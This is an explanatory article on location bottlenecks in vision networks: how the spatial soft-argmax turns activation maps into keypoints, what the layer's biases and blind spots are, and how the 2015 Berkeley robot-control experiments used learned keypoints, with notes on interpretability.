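# Location bottlenecks in vision networks: representations that record where things are instead of what they look like

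## How a network can be made to report locations

A location bottleneck is a stage inside a neural network that passes on only image coordinates. The network processes a picture and reduces it to a short list of points, such as (column 41, row 87) and (column 60, row 12). Its later layers must work from this list alone, which has no separate entries for colour, texture or identity. Researchers call the points keypoints, feature points or landmarks.

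Engineers usually build the bottleneck with a layer called the spatial soft-argmax (or spatial softmax pooling), which came from robot control research in 2015. Coordinates are natural inputs for a robot controller because, for example, it needs a block's position to push the block across a table. People can also inspect the coordinates by drawing them on the image. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025), a paper on making robot controllers robust to visual distraction, describes the layer's output as "compact and interpretable" but cautions that nothing guarantees it isolates the information relevant to the task.

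### Channels, activation maps and pooling

A colour photograph reaches a network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network runs filters over them. Each filter is a small grid of numbers, called weights, perhaps five by five. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products, and writes the total into a new grid at that position. Then it moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the process. The total is high where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights and low elsewhere, and most networks replace negative totals with zero. Because the network uses the same weights at every position, a filter that responds to a red corner on the left of the picture responds to the same corner on the right.

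The grid of values that a filter produces is its activation map, and each map is one channel of the layer's output. Later layers run their filters over earlier activation maps instead of pixels, so their patterns can be more elaborate, progressing from an edge to a handle to perhaps most of a mug. These patterns emerge without anyone choosing them, as training adjusts the weights to make the network better at its task.

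In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) trained a robot controller whose third convolutional layer had 32 channels, each with a 109 by 109 activation map. The layer produced about 380,000 numbers for each camera frame.

Networks that recognise objects reduce such totals by pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in a window, and average pooling keeps only the mean. Usually the windows are small and the network pools several times, so position is lost gradually, but the effect is easiest to see when one window covers a whole map. Suppose a map has five positions in a row, with activations (0, 0, 0, 0, 4). Its maximum is 4 and its average is 0.8. If the object moves to the other end, the activations become (4, 0, 0, 0, 0), but the maximum and average stay the same. The pooled number records how strongly the pattern appeared but not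 where. This is useful for sorting photographs, since a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the frame. But pooling is badly suited to moving an arm, which depends on knowing where things are, so Levine and colleagues left it out of their network.

*Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) uses the term "feature-value representations" for codes that keep how strongly features respond. In *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015) described the alternative, recording locations, as forcing a network to encode "the 'where' rather than the 'what'", and those two terms are still in use.

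The terms "what" and "where" come from neuroscience. In 1982 Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that the primate brain splits vision between a lower, ventral stream that identifies objects and an upper, dorsal stream that locates them. Milner and Goodale (1998), in *The Visual Brain in Action*, summarise the evidence of the time. Monkeys with damage to the end of the ventral stream could no longer tell objects apart by their looks but still managed a task that depended on the position of a landmark, and monkeys with damage to the end of the dorsal stream showed the reverse. Milner and Goodale had already proposed a different division in *Separate visual pathways for perception and action* (1992), in which the ventral stream still identifies objects but the dorsal stream guides action. Their best-known case is a patient, D.F., who could not report the tilt of a slot yet posted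 a card through it accurately, and whose fingers opened to the right width for blocks that she could not tell apart by eye. So the dorsal stream seems to handle size, shape and orientation as well as place. Freud, Behrmann and Snow (2020), in *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?*, go further and argue that neither division fits, because the dorsal stream also contributes to perceiving objects when no action is in prospect. The split between "what" and "where" is therefore dated as an account of the brain, but it works rather better as engineering shorthand, because an engineer can impose it by arithmetic. D.F.'s grasping still hints at a limit, because a hand needs an object's width and tilt, and a single point has neither. Two keypoints at the ends of the object would supply both.

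### From a map to a point

The obvious way to turn an activation map into a position is to take the location of its highest value, an operation called the argmax. This works in a trained network but causes problems during training.

Training usually uses gradient descent. For every weight in the network, the training program computes how much a slight change in that weight would change the final error, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This requires a derivative at each step of the calculation between the filters and the error. If the activations are (0, 0, 3.9, 0, 4), the argmax is position 5. Raising the third activation to 3.95 leaves the argmax at 5, but raising it to 4.01 makes the argmax jump to 3. The derivative is therefore zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist, so the training program cannot work out how to improve the filters below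 the argmax.

The spatial soft-argmax replaces the jump with a slide. Write $a_{cij}$ for the activation of channel $c$ at position $(i, j)$. The layer first converts the map into shares that add up to one, using a function called the softmax:

$$s_{cij} = \frac{e^{a_{cij}/\alpha}}{\sum_{i'j'} e^{a_{ci'j'}/\alpha}}$$

Then it takes the average position, counting each position according to its share:

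$$f_c = \Big(\sum_{ij} i \, s_{cij}, \; \sum_{ij} j \, s_{cij}\Big)$$

The pair of numbers $f_c$ is the keypoint for that channel. If the shares are read as a probability distribution over places, the keypoint is its expected value. If they were sand heaped on a plank, the keypoint would be the point where the plank balances. The exponential exaggerates differences between activations, and lowering the temperature $\alpha$ exaggerates them further. An activation of 4 gets about 55 times the share of an activation of 0 when $\alpha = 1$, and nearly 3,000 times the share when $\alpha = 0.5$. Levine and colleagues used the formula without a temperature, which is equivalent to $\alpha = 1$, while Finn and colleagues learned it during training. In the robot controller with 32 channels, this step turns 380,000 activations into 64 coordinates.

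Nibali, He and colleagues (2018), in *Numerical Coordinate Regression with Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain the change in statistical terms. The argmax reports the mode of the distribution and the soft-argmax reports its mean, and only the mean has a useful derivative. On a single row with keypoint $f$, the derivative with respect to the activation at position $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = \frac{s_k \, (k - f)}{\alpha}$$

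Raising an activation to the right of the keypoint moves the keypoint right, and raising one to the left moves it left, by an amount that depends on the activation's distance from the keypoint and its current share of the total weight. If the network's final output was wrong because a keypoint sat too far left, training can calculate which activations to raise or lower, and from that which filter weights to change. This doesn't require anyone to supply correct positions, because the error can come from a badly rebuilt image or a wrong motor command several layers later.

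A special layer for converting pixels to coordinates is useful because standard layers have trouble learning the conversion. *An Intriguing Failing of Convolutional Neural Networks and the CoordConv Solution* (2018) tested whether networks could learn to output the coordinates of a single white pixel in an image, and found this harder than expected for ordinary stacks of convolutional layers. The other standard option is a fully connected layer, in which every output has a separate trainable weight for every input. Nibali and colleagues point out that if all the objects in the training examples lie in the left half of the image, the weights for the right half are never properly trained, and the network fails on objects that appear there. The soft-argmax avoids this problem because it has almost nothing to learn. *Human Pose Regression by Combining Indirect Part Detection and Contextual Information*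 (2017) builds it from a softmax and two fixed filters as large as the map, one holding the horizontal coordinate of each position and the other the vertical. Once an earlier filter has learned to respond to an elbow, the soft-argmax can locate the elbow anywhere in the image.

Averaging also lets the layer report positions between pixels. Activations of (0, 0, 4, 4, 0) at positions 1 to 5 give a keypoint of about 3.48, where an argmax would give 3 or 4. The gain is largest when the maps are coarse. Nibali and colleagues tested their version of the layer on human pose estimation, where the network must find a person's joints. They compared it with the usual method, which trains each map to resemble a drawn blob and then takes the brightest pixel. Their version did better by 90.5 per cent on 7 by 7 maps and by 2.0 per cent on 56 by 56 maps.

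### A row of five positions

The row of five is enough to show most of what the layer does well and badly. Number the positions 1 to 5.

| Activations | Temperature α | Shares after the softmax | Keypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 4) | 2 | 0.088, 0.088, 0.088, 0.088, 0.649 | 4.12 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 4) | 1 | 0.017, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017, 0.932 | 4.83 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 4) | 0.5 | 0.0003 each for positions 1 to 4, then 0.999 | 5.00 |
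| (0, 0, 4, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.017, 0.017, 0.932, 0.017, 0.017 | 3 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0, 4) | 1 | 0.487, 0.009, 0.009, 0.009, 0.487 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 each | 3 |

When the object is at position 5 and the temperature is 1, the keypoint lands slightly short, at 4.83. Because $e^0$ equals 1, even a position with no activation receives some weight, so the four empty positions to the left of the object pull the keypoint left, and there are none to the right to offset them. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation*, describe this as a systematic bias toward the centre of the map that grows with the object's distance from the centre. In the row, the keypoint covers about 91 per cent of the distance from the middle to the object.

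A row of five flatters the layer, too. On a map of 109 by 109 positions there are 11,880 empty places, each with its small share. A single pixel with an activation of 4 would then hold under half a per cent of the total, and the keypoint would barely leave the centre. To hold the 93 per cent that it holds in the row of five, the pixel would need an activation of about 12. (Real patterns usually excite a patch of neighbouring pixels, which helps.)

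Lowering the temperature fixes the bias but shrinks the gradients. When $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the derivative of the keypoint with respect to the activation at position 5 in the row falls from 0.159 to 0.007, and the derivative at position 1 shrinks from −0.065 to −0.003. The keypoint becomes more accurate but less trainable, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero the layer turns back into the argmax. Gu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and usable gradients. A network can also sharpen its own maps, since doubling every activation has the same effect as halving the temperature. They found that pose networks end up with extremely concentrated maps, and that this reduces accuracy on easy images, where most joints are in plain view. The soft-argmax networks also trained slowly, needing around six times as many passes through the data to reach 80 per cent of their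 final accuracy as networks that trained their maps against drawn blobs. Early in training, the largest shares tend to be in the wrong places, and the derivative is small wherever the share is small.

Their remedy for the bias is to calculate how much the empty positions contributed and subtract it, which is possible if every activation outside the object's neighbourhood is near zero. For the row, the exponentials sum to 58.6, and each of the five positions contributes a baseline of 1 to that sum. Subtracting these baselines leaves all the remaining weight at position 5, so the corrected keypoint is exactly 5.

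Another solution is to drop the exponential and divide each non-negative activation by their sum. Positions with zero activation then get no weight, so the keypoint for (0, 0, 0, 0, 4) is exactly 5. Nibali and colleagues got 86.69 per cent accuracy with this method on a human pose benchmark, compared with 86.81 per cent with the softmax, so the exponential seems far from essential. But if every activation is zero, the simpler formula divides zero by zero, while the softmax still returns an answer.

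In the bottom half of the table, the keypoint is 3 whether there is one object in the middle, two equal objects at the ends with nothing between them, or no object at all. The value is exactly 3 at every temperature, because each row is symmetrical about the middle and the average of a symmetrical distribution is its centre. A later layer that receives only the coordinate therefore cannot tell one object from two, or from none.

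The row (0, 4, 0, 4, 0) also gives 3, so two equal objects can move apart at the same speed while their keypoint stays still. If one of them excites the filter a little less, as in (4, 0, 0, 0, 3), the keypoint lands at 2.11, where there is again no object. Appearance can also shift the keypoint of a single object. If the object's activation at position 5 falls from 4 to 3, for example because of a shadow, the keypoint moves from 4.83 to 4.58 although the object has not moved. The coordinate therefore carries some information about appearance, and coordinates can hide much more of it than this.

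In the paper that coined the robotics usage, Finn and colleagues note that the layer outputs exactly one point per channel, so it has no good way to represent an object hidden behind something or a scene with several copies of the same object. Nibali and colleagues make the related observation that many different maps yield the same coordinates. A pixel with a share of 0.6 and four neighbours with 0.1 each give the same keypoint as a single pixel with a share of 1, and so does a broad smear around the same centre. Both limits arise because the layer reduces an activation map of 11,881 numbers to two.

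The three look-alike rows have different averages (0.8, 1.6 and 0), so average pooling can distinguish them even though the soft-argmax cannot. However, only the soft-argmax can distinguish an object on the left from the same object on the right, because average pooling gives both the same value.

Nibali and colleagues argue that stray activations matter less than one might fear, because a network trained against correct coordinates is penalized for every outlier that shifts the average and so learns not to produce them. This argument is persuasive for pose estimation, where people have labelled the joints. It is weaker for a bottleneck in the middle of a network trained without labels, where a keypoint in the gap between two blocks might serve the task well. Extra channels can help if training happens to give each object its own pattern, but two identical blocks will still excite the same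 filter equally unless their surroundings differ.

One can also check the activation map to see whether the pattern is present. Finn and colleagues added up the shares in a 3 by 3 window around each keypoint and treated the pattern as present only if the sum reached 0.95. The equivalent in the row is the share held by the keypoint's position and its two neighbours, which is 0.97 with one object in the middle, 0.03 with two at the ends and 0.60 on the empty row, so only the single object passes. The check works because it uses the activation map, which comes before the bottleneck. A later layer that receives only the coordinate has no access to the map.

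A person looking at a keypoint drawn on the picture can see at a glance that it is wrong if it falls in the empty space between two blocks. The rest of the network receives only the number 3 and can't check it against the picture.

### Three claims in one word

Researchers who want to understand neural networks take two broad approaches. Some use post hoc analysis, which means they train a model first and study it afterwards, for instance by working out which pixels most affect its output. Others design the model so that some of its internal quantities have a known meaning from the start, and such a model is called interpretable by construction. A location bottleneck is an example of the second approach, because the engineer decides before training that the numbers in the bottleneck will be positions in the image.

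Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, distinguish between generic and specific interpretability. A generic interpretation applies equally to every network with the same architecture, whatever its weights, so it cannot explain what any one trained network computes. Under specific interpretability, different weights correspond to different explicit procedures. They study networks that classify textures, but the distinction also applies here. Describing a soft-argmax layer's output as an average position is a generic interpretation, because it is true whether the network's weights are trained or random.

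So when someone calls a location bottleneck interpretable, it helps to ask which of three claims they have in mind.

The weakest claim is that the output has the form of a location. This needs no experiment and holds even for an untrained network given an image of a blank wall. Each position on the map gets a positive share, and the shares add up to one, so the average position weighted by those shares must fall inside the map, where it can be drawn as a point.

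A stronger claim is that the keypoint is the location of a real object. Whether this is true depends on the particular trained network and can vary between its channels. Testing it requires the true positions of objects, taken from a simulator, a game's memory or human labels, and a criterion for success. A keypoint that tracks an object closely but sits at 4.83 when the object is at 5 would do worse on a strict test of distance, but not on a test of whether the two move together. The claim also doesn't apply to every task. Levine and colleagues concede that not every perception problem can be reduced to a set of locations, and it is hard to say which point in an image would represent whether a bottle is full.

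People who want to check a model's behaviour care most about whether they can understand what it does with a keypoint, and good keypoints don't guarantee that. In the controller that Levine and colleagues trained, the 64 coordinates are combined with readings from the robot's joints and pass through two fully connected layers of 40 units each before they become motor commands. This last part of the network contains about 6,000 of its 92,000 adjustable numbers, and the design gives none of them a meaning. An engineer could be certain that one keypoint sits on a bottle cap without knowing how the arm would respond if the cap were two centimetres to the left. She could at least find out by changing that coordinate by hand and watching the motor commands, and because the coordinate is a position, she would know what her change meant. If she instead raised a pooled feature strength from 0.8 to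 1.6, the change might mean a second object, a brighter one or a closer one.

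## The first robots to act on learned keypoints

The spatial soft-argmax grew out of an attempt to train robots on small amounts of data. In 2015 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, described two systems that used it. Levine and colleagues put the layer in the middle of a network that turned camera images into motor commands and needed known object positions during training. A few months later Finn and colleagues, including all four members of the earlier team, learned keypoints from unlabelled images and then trained controllers to use them.

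Both systems ran on the PR2, a research robot with two arms. A controller drove the seven joints of one arm. Twenty times a second, it took in a colour image of 240 by 240 pixels from a fixed camera and set a torque, or turning force, for each joint.

### From pixels to torques

Robot builders usually split this kind of work between a vision program, which estimated where the bottle was, and a separate control program, which moved the arm to it. Levine and colleagues wanted to know whether a single network would do better if it learned both jobs together. Such a network is a policy, which maps an agent's observations to its actions.

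Their policy is the 32-keypoint controller described earlier, with three convolutional layers before the soft-argmax. The last layers receive the keypoints along with the arm's joint angles, the positions of three points on the gripper, and the speeds of those joints and points. The arm readings don't include the bottle's position, so any information the last layers receive about the world beyond the arm comes through the keypoints.

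Levine and colleagues set the network's 92,000 weights with guided policy search, because trial and error alone would have taken far too long on a real robot, where each trial lasts several seconds. Guided policy search gives the training program information that the finished policy lacks. During training, the robot usually held the target object in its left gripper while the right arm did the task, so the software could calculate the object's position from the left arm's joint angles. Given that position, much simpler controllers could learn the right movements, one for each of several placements of the bottle. The network then learned to produce the same torques from camera images. The training program alternated between these two steps so that the controllers stayed close to movements the network could reproduce.

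The researchers first pretrained the visual layers. The left arm moved the object through random positions while the camera recorded about 1,000 images, and the network learned to predict the 3D positions of three points on the object. The filters in its first layer came from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nobody marked points in the images, but the pretraining that first shaped the keypoints did use true positions.

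The researchers also covered the left arm with cloth so that the network could not infer the object's position from the appearance of the arm holding it. A keypoint on the left elbow would have been useful throughout training, but it would have given the policy the wrong position once the bottle stood on a table.

After pretraining, the researchers first trained the last layers alone, because large initial errors from these untrained layers could have wiped out useful filters in the earlier layers. They then trained all the layers together on the task, which is known as end-to-end training. The whole process took three to four hours per task, with about 15 minutes of robot trials.

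### Four ways to finish the visual layers

Levine and colleagues tested the soft-argmax on the pretraining problem alone, using the shape-sorting cube from one of their tasks. They compared four networks that differed in how they predicted position from the convolutional layers' output. They measured error as the average distance in space between the predicted and true points.

| How the network processes its activation maps | Error (cm) |
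|---|---|
| Softmax, then average position (the soft-argmax) | 1.30 ± 0.73 |
| Softmax, then a fully connected layer | 2.59 ± 1.19 |
| Max pooling in earlier layers, then a fully connected layer | 3.71 ± 1.73 |
| Fully connected layer only | 4.75 ± 2.29 |

The soft-argmax clearly performed best, but reducing maps to points accounts for less than half of its advantage. Adding only the softmax to the fully connected network cut the error by 2.16 cm, and replacing the learned layer with a fixed average cut it by another 1.29 cm. Levine and colleagues say the softmax helps because strong activations suppress weak ones, which are more likely to be mistakes.

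Max pooling discards some of the position information that the test is about, but it probably helped the fully connected network by shrinking the maps and so reducing the number of weights. Without pooling, a single output connected to every activation in the 32 full-size maps needs about 380,000 weights, over four times as many as the entire finished policy, and there were only about 1,000 training images. The soft-argmax adds no weights. Levine and colleagues tried standard remedies for overfitting on the larger networks and saw no significant improvement, though they did not tune filter sizes or channel counts much. The result is therefore good evidence for the soft-argmax on a spatial problem with few examples, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a million images.

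We also can't tell from the 1.30 cm error where the keypoints were. It is the error of the final prediction, which a further layer computes from all 32 keypoints, so a network could predict the cube's position well even if several of its keypoints were on something else.

### How the task moved the keypoints

The main experiment compared three policies. One was trained end to end. Another kept the keypoints from pretraining and trained only the layers above them. The remaining policy received the predicted position of the object in place of the keypoints, much like the usual arrangement of separate vision and control programs. These are the success rates when the target object stood in places that had not come up in training (the hammer test also included new grips):

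| Task | Trained end to end | Keypoints from pretraining | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a coat hanger on a rack | 100% | 87.5% | 58.3% |
| Put a block in a shape-sorting cube | 91.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Fit a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 86.7% | 75.0% | 18.3% |
| Screw a cap on a bottle | 83.3% | 58.3% | not given |

The table is slightly discouraging for anyone who wants robots that people can interpret, because the policy with the most understandable of the three inputs did worst. That input was the predicted position of a named object in ordinary space. The best results came from keypoints that training could move anywhere. Accuracy explains much of the gap. The predicted position was off by about a centimetre, while many of the tasks allowed errors of only a few millimetres, and the control layers could not recover the lost precision. A more accurate position estimate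 might have closed the gap and been just as easy to understand.

Levine and colleagues then drew the keypoints on camera images, before and after end-to-end training. In the bottle task, the pretrained network's points lay only along the bottle's right edge. After training on the task, points lay on both sides and one was on the cap. In the other tasks, the policy's points lay on distinctive places such as the left pole of the clothes rack and the left corners of the cube. Across the tasks, more points lay on the target objects and the robot's arm after end-to-end training, and fewer on the background.

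This is a benefit of the design. A similar comparison of pooled feature strengths would have produced two lists of numbers and nothing to draw. But the evidence consists only of example images. The researchers did not count the points on each object or report how the torques changed when they moved a point.

The pictures also fit the robot's successes and failures. In one test the policy ignored a second bottle in the background, although no such bottle had been there in training. The softmax probably helped, because an object that activates a filter less than the real target gets only a small share of the weight. With clutter, the policy succeeded at the bottle task 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent on the training positions. It tended to do poorly when the backdrop changed drastically, or when other objects touched or partly hid the target.

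Levine and colleagues acknowledged that their keypoints depend on each learned feature always being visible and appearing exactly once, an assumption they call a "drastic simplification".

### Learning keypoints without known positions

A robot can keep track of a bottle during training by holding it in its other gripper, but this doesn't work for a toy brick that slides freely across a table. Levine and colleagues noted that training on such tasks would need something like a motion capture system. Finn and colleagues also pointed to a circularity. The earlier network learned its keypoints by reproducing torques from controllers that could already do the task, and those controllers needed to know where the objects were.

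Finn and colleagues used an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that code. Training uses the difference between the original and the copy, so nobody needs to label the images. In their version, called a spatial autoencoder, the code is a list of keypoints. They described this design as encoding the "where" rather than the "what".

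The researchers first needed images in which the objects moved, so they trained a controller without vision, giving it only the arm's own readings and a target position for the gripper. The training program used each round of five attempts to fit a linear model of how the torques changed the arm's state at each moment. It then computed the best linear controller for that model, limiting how far the new controller could depart from the old one. The blind controller rarely succeeded at tasks that depended on tracking an object, but it reached the right part of the table and knocked objects around, which random movements would seldom have done. About 50 attempts of five seconds each gave 5,000 images per task.

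The encoder has three convolutional layers, with 64, 32 and 16 filters. A soft-argmax with a learned temperature turns the last 16 activation maps into 16 keypoints, or 32 numbers. The decoder is a single linear layer that reconstructs a small grey version of the image. It sets each pixel's brightness to a weighted sum of the 32 coordinates plus a constant, and the weights are the same for every image. The constants can represent whatever never changes, such as the tabletop, so keypoints reduce the reconstruction error only if they vary with something that differs between images. Finn and colleagues found that the keypoints settled on the objects that had moved and not on the background.

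A linear decoder also reconstructs moving objects crudely. If one keypoint moves steadily to the right, each pixel can only get steadily brighter or steadily darker, whereas a real brick darkens a pixel when it arrives and uncovers the table again when it leaves. Later designs drew a blob at each keypoint and gave the decoder those blobs as input.

Rebuilding images well is not enough for control, because the controller also has to predict how the keypoints will move when the arm does. Finn and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training error:

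$$g = \lVert (f_{t+1} - f_t) - (f_t - f_{t-1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $f_t$ is the list of keypoints at time $t$, and each bracket is the movement from one image to the next. The penalty is the squared change between successive movements, so a coordinate that goes from 10 to 12 to 14 has a penalty of 0, while one that goes from 10 to 12 to 20 has a penalty of 36. This allows a keypoint to travel any distance if it moves smoothly. A penalty on movement itself would have favoured keypoints that stay put, which would be useless for following a brick.

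### Deciding which keypoints to trust

Some of the 16 keypoints did not track objects reliably. Finn and colleagues explain that lighting and camera exposure can change suddenly, which alters pixels all over the image although nothing has moved. The decoder receives only coordinates, so the autoencoder can reproduce a darker image only if some coordinate changes when the image darkens. Training therefore produced some keypoints that could still be drawn on the image but moved when the lighting changed. Other keypoints followed a useful object until something hid it, and then wandered.

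The remedy starts with the presence test described earlier, which requires at least 0.95 of a map's total to lie close to its keypoint. The test suits these networks because their trained maps usually put almost all of it in one spot. A range of other thresholds would have given similar results.

Finn and colleagues used the test in two ways. During a run, they tracked each keypoint with a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates an object's position and motion, predicts its next position, and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Their filter used a new measurement only when the keypoint was present. If the gripper hid the brick for a moment, the filter kept predicting the keypoint's position from its estimated motion until the brick reappeared.

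This partly solves the problem of hidden objects, but only by bypassing the bottleneck, because the filter uses a yes-or-no answer for each channel as well as the coordinates. It doesn't solve the problem of repeated objects. Two identical bricks would fail the presence test, so the filter would rely on its old estimate even with both bricks visible.

The researchers also used the presence test to prune keypoints. To set the goal of a task, they arranged the scene as it should look at the end and recorded 50 images of it over two seconds. They used the average keypoint positions as the target and permanently dropped any keypoint that failed the test in even one image. In the rice-scooping task, this left the controller with three of the 16 keypoints.

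Finn and colleagues checked this blunt rule's choices against a slower measure on the rice task, the hardest of the four. A set of keypoints scores well on this measure if the state that includes them predicts the next state and the chosen keypoints predict the discarded ones. Under the second condition, keeping two points on the same object adds little, because each predicts the other. They ranked the keypoints by repeatedly removing the least useful one, and the three that the blunt rule had kept came first, second and fourth. The keypoints near the bottom were always either absent or extremely noisy.

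That is a decent result for a rule with one threshold. But the rule only tests whether a map has a sharp peak in the goal scene, regardless of what the peak is on. It would accept a keypoint on a fixed corner of the table and reject one on an object that the robot needs on the way but that is hidden at the end.

The surviving keypoints then had two jobs. The controller received them, with their velocities, alongside the arm's readings. They also defined success, because training minimised this cost:

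$$\ell = 0.001 \, d^2 + \log(d^2 + \varepsilon) + 0.01 \, \lVert u \rVert^2$$

Here $d$ measures how far the gripper and the keypoints are from their targets, $u$ is the list of torques, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The squared term matters most when the arm is far away, and the logarithm rewards closing the last few millimetres. Because the keypoints are part of the cost function, a bad one does more damage than a faulty sensor would. If a keypoint that tracks exposure is kept, the robot is penalised whenever the lighting differs from that in the goal images, and moving the brick cannot remove the penalty.

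### Results on the robot

Finn and colleagues tried the method on four tasks and compared each controller with one that had no camera. They ran each controller ten times, except in the rope task, where they ran it ten times at each of seven hook positions.

| Task | With keypoints | Without vision |
|---|---|---|
| Push a lego block 30 cm (mean distance from goal) | 0.9 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Drop a bag from a spoon into a bowl | 10/10 | 1/10 |
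| Scoop a bag of rice into a bowl with a spatula | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| Hang a loop of rope on a hook | 60/70 | 7/70 |

For the rope, they trained a separate controller at each of four hook positions, 8 cm apart, and then a single neural network to replace all four. The network succeeded in 35 of 40 trials at those positions and 25 of 30 at the three midpoints between them. When it failed, it often missed by only a millimetre or two, while the controller without vision was typically off by several centimetres.

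Each controller needed only 10 to 15 minutes of robot time, including the attempts that supplied images for the autoencoder.

These results show that the tasks need vision and that the keypoints provided enough visual information to do them, but not whether another 32-number summary of the image would have worked as well. To test this, Finn and colleagues trained two ordinary autoencoders on the same lego images. One followed a 2012 design and had a code of 10 numbers. The other was a more recent type with max pooling and a code of 32 numbers. The researchers also tested their own method with parts removed. In the table, a lower reconstruction loss means a more faithful copy of the image.

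| What the controller received | Reconstruction loss | Distance from goal (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Arm readings only | none | 4.6 ± 3.3 |
| 2012 autoencoder, 10 numbers | 7.23 | 8.4 ± 6.5 |
| 2012 autoencoder with velocity penalty | 7.43 | 9.7 ± 8.0 |
| Pooling autoencoder, 32 numbers | 5.29 | 24.3 ± 6.0 (unstable) |
| Pooling autoencoder with velocity penalty | 5.33 | 30.0 ± 0.0 (unstable) |
| All 16 keypoints, no pruning | 6.01 | 30.0 ± 0.0 (unstable) |
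| Pruned keypoints, no velocity penalty | 6.07 | 5.1 ± 1.5 |
| Pruned keypoints with velocity penalty | 6.01 | 0.9 ± 0.3 |

"Unstable" marks the controllers that failed to train. A distance of 30 cm is the full length of the push, so robots with that result made no progress.

The pooling autoencoder reconstructed the images about 12 per cent better than the spatial autoencoder did, but it did not produce a stable controller. Its lower reconstruction error contradicts an earlier claim in the paper that the spatial design beats architectures focused on the "what" at reconstruction as well as at control. Finn and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss the results, though the claim does hold against the 2012 autoencoder. The results suggest that reconstruction is a poor guide to control. Removing the velocity penalty raised the reconstruction loss only from 6.01 to 6.07, yet the block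 ended up more than five times as far from its goal. The loss is averaged over pixels, and a lego block covers few of them, so a code can lower the loss by getting the lighting right while still representing the block imprecisely.

The failure without pruning matters more for the idea of a location bottleneck, because it shows that encoding features as locations is not enough to make them useful for control. The network, its keypoints and its loss of 6.01 were the same. The only difference was that the controller received all 16 keypoints, good and bad, and as a result it never learned to push the block.

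Pruning also makes the comparison between "where" and "what" less clean than it looks, because the pooling autoencoder's code was not pruned. The fair comparison is with the unpruned set of keypoints, which also has 32 numbers, and both failed. Every 32-number code in the table gave an unstable controller, and every smaller code gave a stable one, even if it performed badly. Size could well be part of the reason, since each number in the code is paired with a velocity, and the method has to estimate how all of them respond to the torques from only five attempts at a time. Cutting the pooling autoencoder's code down to a few numbers and trying again would have helped. The presence test can't select those numbers, since pooled features have no peak to check, but the slower measure of predictiveness could. Without that experiment, the table is better evidence that bad keypoints are easy to discard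 than that locations make better inputs than feature strengths.

Every visual controller except the complete one also did worse on average than the controller with no camera, although the gap between 5.1 and 4.6 cm is well within the noise. The experiment covered only one task, with ten runs per controller.

A later comparison by another laboratory helps to separate the effect of using point coordinates from the effect of how they are learned. In *Self-Supervised Correspondence in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, Florence, Manuelli and Tedrake (2019) trained simulated robots to copy expert demonstrations of four tasks. Some policies received the true image coordinates of points on the object. Others received 16 keypoints from a network almost identical to the Berkeley networks, trained either as an autoencoder or end to end.

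| Simulated task | True image coordinates | Keypoints from autoencoder | Keypoints trained end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a box that shifts | 94.1% | 8.1% | 43.0% |
| Reach a box that shifts and turns | 95.6% | 61.1% | 32.2% |
| Push a box | 100% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Push a plate | 92.0% | 53.0% | 5.5% |

So a few image coordinates are enough input for all four tasks, provided they are the right ones. The learned keypoints usually didn't supply the right coordinates, and neither way of training them was reliably better. Florence and colleagues were promoting a rival method and left out the pretraining on object positions that Levine and colleagues had used, and they accept that more tuning might have improved these baselines. But the low scores are consistent with *Tracking Object Positions in Reinforcement Learning* (Cramer, Reiher and Trimpe, 2023), in which a reimplementation of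 the 2015 autoencoder tracked neither the cube nor its target in a simulated pushing task.

### What an observer could learn

By plotting a keypoint's path during a run, the Berkeley researchers could see that it was jagged and that the Kalman filter smoothed it. They could also show that end-to-end training had moved points onto the bottle. But they could not measure how closely a keypoint followed the real lego block, because the purpose of the method was to work without the block's true position.

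The pruning step that rescued the lego controller was automatic, though. A program applies a threshold to the activation maps, and nobody has to look at the keypoints. The success of pruning therefore shows that the layer has a useful internal check, but not that a person can tell good keypoints from bad ones by eye. That might be difficult, because in a still image a keypoint that responds to exposure looks like any other dot and may even lie on the block. To catch it, a person would have to watch it over time and notice that it moved when the light changed, even though the block stayed still.

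The controllers that Finn and colleagues trained for the lego, bag and rice tasks did offer an opening that the larger network of Levine and colleagues lacked. Each computes its average torques with a linear formula,

$$u_t = K_t x_t + k_t$$

where $x_t$ contains the arm's readings, the keypoints and all their velocities, and $K_t$ and $k_t$ are fixed numbers for each moment of the run. An entry of $K_t$ is therefore the amount by which one joint's torque changes when one keypoint moves by one pixel. In the rice task, three keypoints have six coordinates and six velocities, so with seven joints there are 84 such numbers at each of the 100 time steps. That is a lot to read, but each number has a plain meaning, and an engineer could use them to work out how the arm would react if the bag of rice lay slightly further left. Finn and colleagues were after a robot that worked, and they report no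 analysis of this kind. The rope task gave up the advantage, since a neural network replaced the linear controllers.

Neither team tested whether the keypoints helped people understand the robot. A simple test would show people the first seconds of a run, with or without the points drawn in, and ask them whether the robot would succeed. The rope task would have been a hard case because many of its failures were misses of a millimetre or two, which is probably less than the width of a pixel in the robot's camera image.

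## Separating location from appearance with pairs of images

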